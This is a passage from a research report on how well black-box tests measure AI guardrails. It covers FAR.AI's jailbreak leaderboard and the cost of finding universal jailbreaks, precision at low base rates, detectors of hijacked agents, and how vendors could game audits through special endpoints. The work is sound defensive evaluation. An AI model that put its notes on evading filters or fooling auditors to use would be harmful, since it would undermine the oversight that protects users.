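The same problem affects filters for agents' actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that an extra set of rules reduced a filter's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing new when three LLM judges also checked the actions.

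### What a test of whole systems can rank

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tests hosted models together with all the safeguards their companies put around them. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared four companies' flagship models on requests for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers tried the same 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each system, 1,000 of them random and 500 chosen by an expert. They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five domains.

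| System | Plain requests answered | Plain requests blocked by the API | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 40% | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 20% | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 25% | 63 | 385 | $58 |

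The first two columns of results come from a separate test without jailbreaks, in which the researchers sent each request ten times. They counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. The blocking rates are averages over the domains and include only blocks that occurred before the model wrote anything.

The conditions differed slightly because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with less reasoning than the others in the first round of attacks. Less reasoning usually makes a model easier to break, so this probably didn't help them. In a check against human labels, the automatic grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes, so the true jailbreak counts may be higher. Neither problem plausibly explains a difference between zero and hundreds of jailbreaks.

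The costs of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who needs only one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

They assume that the attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100. They also adjust for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different tricks. In the four domains where the search succeeded, the resulting estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

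Both measures estimate how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a reusable attack on a given system. This is useful to a company choosing between complete systems, or to a government worried about the easiest one to misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

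The figure of over $14,000 is a lower bound that applies only if a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind. It reflects how much FAR.AI searched, so it doesn't measure whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound for biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

These costs can't be used to rank the companies' filters. FAR.AI's definition of safeguards includes refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning, and an attack has to get past all of them. A system could be expensive to break because it has an excellent filter, or because it has a well-trained model behind a poor filter.

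Even without jailbreaks, the guardrail's contribution to safety can differ greatly between applications. On plain requests about explosives, Claude's API blocked every attempt, OpenAI's blocked between 6% and 11%, and Google's blocked none. Yet the three systems together answered only one of these requests, so most of the refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro must have come from the model or a later safeguard. Claude Fable 5 might also have refused every request without its filter, but the test can't show this because the API never let the model answer.

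The APIs' blocking rates don't consistently match the estimated costs of finding a universal jailbreak. All four APIs blocked at least 80% of plain requests about biology, the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak. The filters may be responsible, but the companies may also have trained their models especially carefully on biology. In other domains, Grok 4.5's API blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests and no cyber requests, but the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak was lower for chemistry ($102) than for cyber attacks ($206).

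To rank the filters, an evaluator would have to put each one in front of the same model and compare the results with those of the model alone. Researchers can do this with open classifiers and open models, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* shows. For the four systems on the leaderboard, only the companies can switch off a filter or connect it to another model.

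## What do black-box results say about protection in real use?

A black-box test tells an operator what share of harmful test prompts and what share of harmless ones a guardrail flagged. The operator wants to know how much harm the guardrail will stop among its own users and how many harmless requests it will block. To estimate this from the test rates, the operator has to assume that they are close to the true rates for prompts of that kind, that live requests resemble the test prompts, and that users won't change their behaviour in response to the filter. The usefulness of the flags also depends on how common harmful requests are. The estimate is out of date once the vendor changes the service, and it describes the guardrail alone only if the main model's refusals are counted separately.

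### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose an operator gets one million requests a month, and 100 of them are harmful. If its guardrail has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it catches 95 of the harmful requests. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

The share of flags that are right is the precision. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

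precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this formula to the same guardrail at four base rates.

| Harmful share of requests | Caught per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 79% | 746,429 | 1,071 | 99.9% |

The last row uses the same share of harmful requests as BELLS-O's content moderation test, 1,100 of 1,400. A buyer who calculated precision from such a test would expect almost every flag to be right.

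Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors that search records of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. They audited eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. With the same error rates, about 80% of alerts would be correct on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions.

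A limit on false positives can also allow more false alarms than it seems to. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a guard of that name, sets each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. The guard then catches 78.6% of harmful requests and a DeepSeek model catches 46.6%, although their F1 scores are almost identical. This method is useful for comparing classifiers, but in the example of one million requests, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 50,000 false alarms and 79 harmful requests caught, so only about one flag in 640 would be correct.

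A guardrail with low precision can still be useful. If flagged users only have to rephrase, 5,000 false alarms in a million requests may be acceptable for 95 catches. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each flag, the reviews take about 170 hours. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that, in fraud detection, more false alarms may be justified when a flag triggers a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because operators rarely know their own. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, since harm may be more common among them.

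Computer security teams have the same problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre, made by Yang and other researchers, where 24,000 to 134,000 alerts arrived each day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. But many of the others were not detector errors, since 27% were failed attacks and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. Guardrail operators should decide in advance whether a flag on a failed or harmless attempt counts as a false alarm.

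### What a perfect score can hide

Several systems in BELLS-O, including Qwen3Guard-8B, flagged none of the 300 harmless requests. To see which false-positive rates this result leaves open, suppose the true rate is f. Each harmless prompt then passes with probability 1 − f, and n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of f at which a perfect score would occur only 5% of the time:

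(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so:

f ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The 3 changes with the confidence level; for 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6.

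With 300 prompts the limit is 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms in the example of one million requests. Waibl and colleagues give 1.3% for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which is more cautious. The share of flags that are right could range from below 1%, if the true rate is 1%, to 100%, if it is zero. An operator therefore learns almost nothing about precision from a perfect score on 300 harmless prompts when harm is this rare.

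For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to run about 32,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

The rule also applies to misses. Qwen3Guard-8B caught all 100 requests in BELLS-O's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could still miss up to 3% of such requests. A zero count is also only as reliable as the search for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In a guardrail test, a program that discards provider blocks as errors could produce a false zero.

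### Nine thousand prompts from eleven requests

The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent. BELLS-O's BET set has 9,069 prompts, but Waibl and colleagues built them from eleven base requests, ten harmful and one harmless, by applying up to 843 combinations of jailbreak techniques to each. If a guardrail easily detects one harmful request, it will probably catch many disguised versions of that request, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would.

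Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size:

design effect ≈ 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within a group

effective sample size = number of prompts / design effect

The harmful part of BET has 8,233 prompts, or about 823 per request. Its design effect is about 53, which requires a correlation of only 0.06 between versions of the same request. The effective sample size is therefore about 155 independent prompts (8,233/53).

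GPT-5-mini caught 89.1% of the harmful BET prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 88.4% to 89.8%. Waibl and colleagues account for the shared requests and report an interval from 84.3% to 93.9%. This adjustment increases the margin of error by a factor of the square root of 53, or about seven.

Their own jailbreak set is smaller but more informative about requests in general. Its 5,507 harmful prompts come from 620 base requests, and the median design effect of 1.8 leaves an effective sample size of about 3,000. BET is better for comparing techniques because it applies hundreds of combinations to the same few requests.

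All the harmless BET prompts share one base request, so nobody can estimate how much BET's false-positive rate would vary with a different request, and Waibl and colleagues give no interval for the rate. False-positive rates can differ widely between prompt sets. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 2.2% of the harmless BET prompts but 31.0% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, another set of disguised requests.

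### From test prompts to live traffic

Even a precise estimate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Waibl and colleagues tested no live traffic and no attacks that unfold over several turns. An operator can partly adjust for a different mix of harms by weighting the detection rate for each type:

live detection rate = sum over types of (share of live harm × detection rate for that type)

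In BELLS-O, the OpenAI moderation endpoint had detection rates of 95% for physical harm and 38% for the category that includes scams. If scams made up 80% of an operator's harmful requests and physical harm the rest, the expected detection rate would be 49%. With the shares reversed, it would be 84%. These estimates assume that the rate for each type is the same for live requests, which may be longer, vaguer or in another language.

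Changing the test prompts can affect a guardrail's miss rate more than changing its weights. Qwen3Guard-8B missed about 5% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran the same model on 13 public datasets and found an average miss rate of 46%. The two results don't contradict each other, because several of those datasets contain prompt injections, which Qwen3Guard was not built to detect. But an operator whose traffic includes such attacks shouldn't expect a 5% miss rate.

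Results also depend on which harmless items a test includes. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, the detector's precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the share of deliberately difficult harmless sessions changed. A test can overstate false alarms in ordinary traffic if it is full of difficult harmless items, or understate them if it leaves such items out, as BELLS-O's content moderation test does.

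Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on one benchmark of agent records and tested them on another. None told attacks from harmless records better than chance on the new benchmark, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One detector had reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on that second benchmark. Within each benchmark, surface features such as fixed attack strings separated attacks from harmless records, so a detector could score well without learning to recognise a hijacked agent.

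AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal, did much better. Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on either benchmark, and it scored 0.930 on the second. But with an open model and its standard decision rule, only 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate, so a detector that transfers well to new data can still raise mostly false alarms.

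### Users who adapt

People react to a guardrail's verdicts, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't capture. A customer whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it or leave, and someone with harmful intentions may keep trying.

Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of harmful test prompts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. A person who learns from each refusal may do better than this, while 20 versions of a request that the guardrail detects easily may all fail. The 5% miss rate is therefore not an upper limit on a persistent adversary's chance of success.

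Ray uses a finite set of labelled examples to give a mathematical guarantee that limits the miss rate. The guarantee requires harmful examples and harmful live actions to be exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from the same source. An adversary who chooses actions because they get past the guardrail breaks this condition. The guarantee then needs an extra safety margin, which covers differences between the examples and live actions only up to an assumed size. A guardrail could also satisfy the guarantee by blocking everything, so an operator still has to measure false alarms.

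Evaluators can let a tester adapt within a stated budget and report how often the tester succeeds. This is much better evidence about adversaries than a fixed test, but it covers only that budget and the methods the tester tried. Operators can also look at an account's whole history, where 20 refused attempts in an hour stand out. A test of single prompts doesn't measure this advantage.

### Reading a sample of the traffic

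An operator can avoid unrepresentative test prompts by having people label real requests. The operator needs two samples, one of flagged requests to estimate precision and one of passed requests to estimate misses.

The first takes little work. In the example of one million requests, reviewers who read 500 of the roughly 5,095 flagged requests would find about nine harmful ones, giving an estimated precision of 1.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.4%.

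Misses are much harder to estimate, because only five of the roughly 995,000 requests that passed are harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would probably find none. By the rule of three, finding none would mean that up to 0.03% of the passed requests, or about 300, could be harmful. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 100%. To support a claim of at least 90% detection, reviewers would have to read about 280,000 passed requests without finding a harmful one.

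Operators can find misses more efficiently by sampling more heavily where they expect them, for example among requests that scored just below the threshold or that a second guardrail flagged. They then have to weight each result to account for how likely they were to sample it. If both guardrails miss a type of harm, this method will probably miss it too.

Statistics that an operator collects automatically can't replace the labels. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents in production that logs allow and block rates and compares the active policy with a shadow policy. The paper warns that neither the rates nor the disagreements between the two policies estimate error, because a verdict that agrees with the active policy can still be wrong. They can still help an operator find requests worth reviewing.

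*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows how much automatic checks can miss. The study examined a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using program-generated conversations. In one batch of 100, the automatic gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220, the LLM judge behind the gate noted a suspected fault in 125, but nobody had connected its assessments to the gate, which reacted only to technical failures and fixed rules. Someone who saw only the gate's output might have concluded that the judge could not detect problems. Human review needs checking too. In another batch, a second round of checks confirmed 85 of the 147 suspected issues that reviewers had raised.

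### Correcting for a grader's errors

A model that grades traffic can read far more of it than people can. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work back from the share of items it flags to the true harmful share. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978, does this by solving the earlier equation for a grader's measured rate:

t = (p − f) / (d − f)

Here t is the true share of harmful answers, p is the share the grader flags, d is the grader's detection rate, and f is its false-positive rate. In the earlier example, a grader with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 6.5% of all answers. The formula recovers the true share, (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 2%.

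In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a confidence interval that accounts for error in p, d and f. Evaluators estimate d and f from a human-labelled calibration set. This set can contain a much larger share of harmful items than the traffic, so estimating d takes fewer labels. But the grader must have the same error rates on the calibration set as on the traffic.

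The correction works badly when d and f are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can then widen sharply. The correction also fails if the system never flags anything. If p and f are both zero and d is above zero, the formula gives a harmful share of zero, whatever the true share is. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that no correction could recover the true rate of defects for the ordering agent's gate, which reported no failures.

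The correction is also unreliable when harm is rare. Suppose the evaluator estimates the grader's 5% false-positive rate from 1,000 harmless requests. That estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which becomes 1.8 points in the corrected share. In the example of one million requests, the true share is 0.01%, so the margin is about 180 times as large as the share itself. The formula can even return a negative share.

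Labelling live traffic directly may be a better use of the same human effort. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling. By that condition, a grader that catches 80% of rare harm is worth using only if its false-positive rate is below about half the share of answers that are harmful. If 0.01% of answers are harmful, the grader must raise fewer than about one false alarm per 20,000 harmless answers. The correction is therefore much more useful for a test with many harmful answers than for ordinary traffic.

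### Estimating errors without reading the traffic

Some operators may not let people read their customers' requests. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft designed CorrectGuard for this situation. A second model receives a request and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. This model learns from public datasets with known labels, so nobody has to read the live traffic. In a stricter version, it receives only a noisy digital fingerprint of the request instead of the text.

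Faulkner and colleagues used 13 datasets, testing the second model on each one after it had learned only from the others. They used three open guardrails in place of closed commercial ones. GPT-5.4 performed best when given ten labelled examples in its prompt. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy of assuming that every verdict is right, which equals the guardrail's own accuracy.

| Guardrail | Assuming every verdict is right | CorrectGuard's best version | Held-out datasets on which it helped |
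|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The average gains are large, but for Qwen3Guard the method did not help on more than half of the unseen datasets. For two of the three guardrails, Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, did worse on average than assuming every verdict is right. The fingerprints added at most three percentage points.

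Some of the gain probably reflects GPT-5.4's strength as a classifier. If an operator reversed every verdict that GPT-5.4 marked as wrong, the guardrail's accuracy would be exactly that in the third column. Operators who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on all their traffic might do better to use it as the guardrail.

The benefit also shrank as the guardrails became more accurate, which matters for live traffic. In the example of one million requests, the guardrail gives the wrong verdict on only about 0.5% of them, so assuming that every verdict is right would be about 99.5% accurate. A second model that is 80% accurate would do far worse.

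CorrectGuard's scores are more useful for choosing which verdicts to check. Using the scores of the best second model for each guardrail, an operator could keep 38% to 52% of the verdicts, with a 15% error rate among those kept, and send the rest to a stronger system. But the scores can't be read as probabilities. On unseen datasets, even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so an operator who averaged the scores to estimate the guardrail's overall accuracy could be wrong by a similar amount. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking verdicts, not for measuring accuracy.

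### What outsiders can't see, and what they can refute

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from two stronger kinds. White-box access covers a system's weights and internal computations, and "outside-the-box" access covers information such as training data, source code, deployment details and the developer's test results.

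They argue that black-box tests miss problems for three reasons. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. Finally, a developer who knows the test can correct the system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

With white-box access to a guardrail, an auditor could search systematically for failures using its internal computations. With outside-the-box access, the auditor could find out whether the vendor had trained on the test prompts. Casper and colleagues describe ways to limit the risk of leaks, including secure research environments and legal agreements. But an operator could not learn from either kind of access how common harm is in its own traffic or how its users will respond to being blocked, so that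 evidence has to come from real use.

Companies have defended black-box audits. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than accessing its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Behavioural tests can refute a claim of protection even if the evaluator knows nothing about the system's internals. If a vendor says that its service blocks every request of a certain kind, one repeatable counterexample proves the claim wrong. If the vendor claims a detection rate of 95%, an evaluator can send 100 independent requests of that kind. A service that met the claim would detect 89 or fewer of them only about 1% of the time, so detecting only 80 would be strong evidence against the claim.

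The vendor could object that the requests were unrepresentative or wrongly labelled, so the evaluator should agree on the category's definition with the vendor before testing. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it. A service that caught 95 of the 100 requests might still catch only 89% of all requests in that category, and the result would be little evidence of how well it catches other kinds.

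### Which claims can the evidence support?

The table grades claims by how well black-box evidence can support them, from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | "On this date, the service flagged 95% of these prompts." | The exact configuration, every request and every raw reply |
| Strong | "The service does not block every request of this kind." | One repeatable counterexample with a label that people have checked |
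| Strong | "The service falls short of its claimed detection rate." | Independent requests of the agreed kind, and a shortfall too large for chance |
| Moderate | "The service catches about 95% of requests like these." | A random sample from a defined group of requests, with an interval adjusted for shared base requests |
| Moderate | "At most 1% of our harmless requests trigger a flag." | At least 300 independent harmless requests from the operator's own traffic, with no flags, or a larger sample with few |
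| Moderate | "About 2% of our flags are right." | Human labels for a random sample of live flags |
| Weak without much more data | "The service catches at least 90% of the harm in our traffic." | Human labels for a very large sample of passed requests, or a smaller sample weighted towards likely misses |
| Weak without much more data | "Getting past the service takes considerable effort." | Tests with testers who adapt, with their methods and budget stated; the claim covers only those |
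| Unsupportable from outside | "The vendor's classifier is better than its competitor's." | Access to both classifiers without their wrappers |
| Unsupportable from outside | "The guardrail, not the model, prevents the harm." | The same test with the guardrail removed, which usually requires the operator's help |
| Unsupportable | "The service never flags harmless requests." | No finite number of tests is enough |
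| Unsupportable | "No adversary can get past the service." | No finite number of tests is enough |

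## How can one study combine both designs, and what must be disclosed?

One study can serve both buyers and researchers if it first tests each guardrail as deployed and then changes one condition at a time. The difference in results between consecutive steps measures the effect of that change. With a commercial API, the evaluator can only partly carry out some steps, and the rest depends on what the vendor will disclose.

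### A protocol in six steps

Suppose an evaluator compares three guardrails. A commercial API and an open classifier both return scores, while an LLM judge answers only yes or no. The evaluator sets thresholds on 3,000 harmless prompts and measures results on a separate test set of 1,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts. The figures in the table are invented.

| Step | API: caught | API: false positives | Classifier: caught | Classifier: false positives | Judge: caught | Judge: false positives |
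|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented defaults | 92% | 6% | 82% | 1% | 88% | 2% |
| 2. Common policy | 90% | 4% | 83% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 3. Matched thresholds | 87% | 2% | 85% | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| 4. Classifier in a known wrapper | not run | not run | 89% | 2% | not run | not run |

Step 1 runs each guardrail at its documented default. The API's detection rate is ten points higher than the classifier's, but it raises six times as many false alarms. Documentation can leave gaps that the evaluator has to fill. For example, OpenAI advised customers of its moderation endpoint to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2025 audit that it didn't explain what to do if only one piece is flagged. A general-purpose model has no default setting as a guardrail, so the evaluator should choose a prompt before seeing any results.

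Step 2 gives all three systems the same policy, as far as their interfaces allow. The judge gets the full text. The classifier gets the same rules in its template, although its training limits how closely it follows them. The API can't take a policy as input, so the evaluator can only switch off the categories that the policy doesn't cover. The vendor's own definitions still apply to the remaining categories, so this doesn't put the API under the common policy. The change in each system's results from step 1 shows how much the adjustment matters for that system.

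Step 3 matches the systems' false-positive rates. The judge has no threshold, so its rate becomes the target. If it flags 60 of the 3,000 calibration prompts, the evaluator sets the other two systems' thresholds so that each also flags 60, and applies these thresholds to the scores saved in step 2. The API's lead over the classifier, which was ten points at the defaults and seven under the common policy, falls to two. Most of the original lead therefore came from settings, though changing the threshold before the policy might change how much of the effect is attributed to each.

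Some APIs offer only a few sensitivity levels. Suppose one level catches 84% with 1% false positives and the next catches 90% with 4%. Sending a random third of requests to the more sensitive level would catch 86% with 2% false positives. No operator has to run the service this way, but the calculation gives a fair figure to compare with the other systems.

In step 4, the evaluator tests the classifier with and without a wrapper they wrote, such as one that decodes disguised text and adds a word list. They have to match the threshold again because the word list causes extra false alarms. Detection rises from 85% to 89%, and since the weights are the same, the wrapper must account for the gain. The API's 87% lies between the two results, so an ordinary wrapper could explain its whole lead over the bare classifier, though this step can't show whether it does.

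Step 5 tests the whole application. The evaluator runs the main model alone and then behind each guard at the settings from step 3. Suppose the model alone gives 150 harmful answers to the 1,000 harmful requests, and this falls to 30 behind the API, 45 behind the bare classifier and 25 behind the judge. The classifier misses 50 more requests than the judge, but only 20 more harmful answers reach the user, because the model refuses many of the requests the classifier misses. This step measures the benefit of the whole service, so the vendor's secrecy doesn't limit it. The evaluator should also run the harmless requests to count how many more of them each guard blocks.

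If the guards check only requests, the evaluator can estimate these results by combining one undefended run with the guards' verdicts from step 3. The evaluator still needs a smaller live test to find faults such as time-outs.

In step 6, the evaluator repeats the study later. Hartmann and colleagues did this for two of their three experiments after about three months and got consistent results. Suppose that in the repeat, the API catches 91% of harmful prompts with 4% false positives at its old threshold, while the saved classifier's results are unchanged. This suggests that the service changed, not the test code. The evaluator then adjusts the API's threshold to give 2% false positives again. If the API now catches 87%, as before, the service mainly flags prompts more readily than it did. If it still catches 91%, it has become better at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but the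 evaluator can't tell whether the vendor improved the classifier or the wrapper.

The work is manageable. Steps 1 to 3 take 11,000 calls per system, or about three hours at one request per second, the limit Hartmann and colleagues faced with Perspective. Waibl and colleagues paid 95 cents per 1,000 items to run GPT-5.2 in their test of answers, so 11,000 calls would cost roughly $10, or more with a long policy in the prompt. Getting access can be harder. Waibl and colleagues could use some commercial guardrails only through free tiers, with quotas too small for a single pass through the test.

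### What to report, and why

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For a guardrail study, that means disclosing at least the following.

| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date | First and last day of each run | The vendor may update the service during the study |
| Region | Where the requests came from | Distance affects speed, and vendors may update regions at different times |
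| Access path | Vendor's API, another host, an intermediary or the web product | Each may add its own filters and serving settings |
| Identifier | The name requested and the name returned | An alias or redirect can lead to a different model |
| Settings | Thresholds, detectors, temperature, length limits and retries | Each can change verdicts without any change in the model |
| Policy | The full text, or the categories switched on | Readers need to know what the system was supposed to flag |
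| Raw outputs | Every reply, with scores and stop reasons | Others can apply different scoring rules without new calls |
| Missing verdicts | Number and cause, for harmful and harmless items separately | An application may block these requests or let them through |
| Provider blocks | Number, for harmful and harmless items separately | The host's filter made these decisions, not the judge |
| Uncertainty | Intervals and paired tests | A small lead may be due to chance |
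| Funding | Who paid, gave free access or reviewed the results | Readers can look for conflicts of interest |

Waibl and colleagues publish most of this, and their paper shows why the details matter. They timed hosted systems from a server in the United States, sending one request at a time, but made the repeated runs from a European connection with eight requests in parallel. All their speed figures come from the US runs. They also disclose a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and declare no competing interests.

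In their paired tests, the size of a lead did not alone determine whether it was statistically significant. Qwen3Guard-8B beat PolyGuard-Qwen by 2.0 points on harmful requests and Ministral-3B by 1.9, but only the first lead was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen3Guard-8B's disagreements with PolyGuard-Qwen were more one-sided, splitting 34 prompts to 12 in its favor, compared with 46 to 25 against Ministral-3B.

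Evaluators should also save the exact prompts they sent, including the template. Facchini was able to reuse the prompts from the 2025 bias audit a year later only because the finished prompt files still existed.

Publishing raw outputs can be dangerous when they contain working attacks or harmful instructions. Waibl and colleagues review requests for their datasets and grant access for stated research purposes. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks out of its leaderboard tests, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. An evaluator can publish the counts and conditions and share the sensitive text only with vetted researchers.

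### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Vendors disclose much less. Of the five moderation services in Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit, only two gave a date for their model, and only Amazon named the type of model it used.

Vendors have some good reasons for this. Hartmann and colleagues mention the fear of revealing trade secrets and helping people evade moderation. Vendors also have to respond quickly to new attacks, and a long notice period would leave a known weakness open. Casper and colleagues add less flattering motives, since an audit can reveal poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability.

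Buyers need to know whether the service they use has changed since it was tested, and auditors need to know what caused a result. A vendor's own accuracy figures can't replace this information. Jigsaw reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on three other datasets.

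Security is a strong reason to withhold word lists and exact scores, but a weak reason to withhold version numbers. An attacker who knows the word list can avoid the words on it, and one who sees exact scores can keep rewording a prompt until the score drops. A version number is far less useful to an attacker, who can already detect many updates by resending a prompt that used to work. Trade secrecy is a good reason to protect weights and training data, but hardly a reason to withhold the date of the last update. The need for speed is a reason to avoid long advance notice, but providers can still tell customers on the day of the change.

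Hartmann and colleagues cite Perspective as proof that more openness is possible, because Jigsaw published model cards, some evaluation data and advice on thresholds. The example only partly supports their point, since Jigsaw was far less open about its updates.

### Stamps, notices, frozen versions and confidential access

A version stamp is a code that a service returns with each verdict and that changes whenever the service changes. One example is Lakera's build information, which includes the model version and the code revision, according to *Lakera Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation. Mozilla.ai's library leaves this information off by default, so evaluators have to switch it on before they start. Facchini recommends that every response from a hosted model identify the model requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system.

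A useful stamp would change with the filters, default settings and serving software as well as the model. In Facchini's audit, Claude Fable 5.1's results changed within five weeks while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Outsiders would still have to trust the vendor to update the stamp, so repeated tests are needed as a check.

Change notices tell customers what the vendor altered and when. Vendors promise notice periods for language models in documentation that they can edit, and OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, which would probably cover many urgent guardrail updates. A same-day notice that lists the affected categories is therefore more realistic than months of warning, and it would be enough to prompt a new test. Facchini suggests adding notice and stability clauses to contracts, which currently lack them.

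With a frozen test endpoint, the vendor would keep an old version running for evaluators after customers had moved to a new one. An evaluator could then test both versions on the same day with the same code and attribute any difference to the update. The vendor would need computing power to run the old version, and would have to restrict access to it because its known weaknesses would remain. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. Saved weights would make a frozen endpoint possible, but they wouldn't restore the filters and settings originally used with the model.

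Evaluators would learn the most from confidential access. Casper and colleagues describe evaluators who work at the developer's premises, or who run their own programs on its servers without being able to copy the weights. Developers could also give evaluators a mock model to write tests on, then run those tests on the real one. Outside AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses. An evaluator with this access could repeat step 4 on the vendor's own classifier and find out how much of the API's performance comes from its wrapper. The public would have to rely on that evaluator's account, so the access agreement should guarantee the evaluator's right to publish error rates and test conditions.

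### Checking the audit interface against the public one

A special endpoint for evaluators could let the vendor run a better or stricter system there than the one customers get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) studies this problem for discrimination audits. If the auditor has only the audit interface, a company can return answers that pass the test and are consistent with each other, and the auditor cannot tell from them that the system was substituted.

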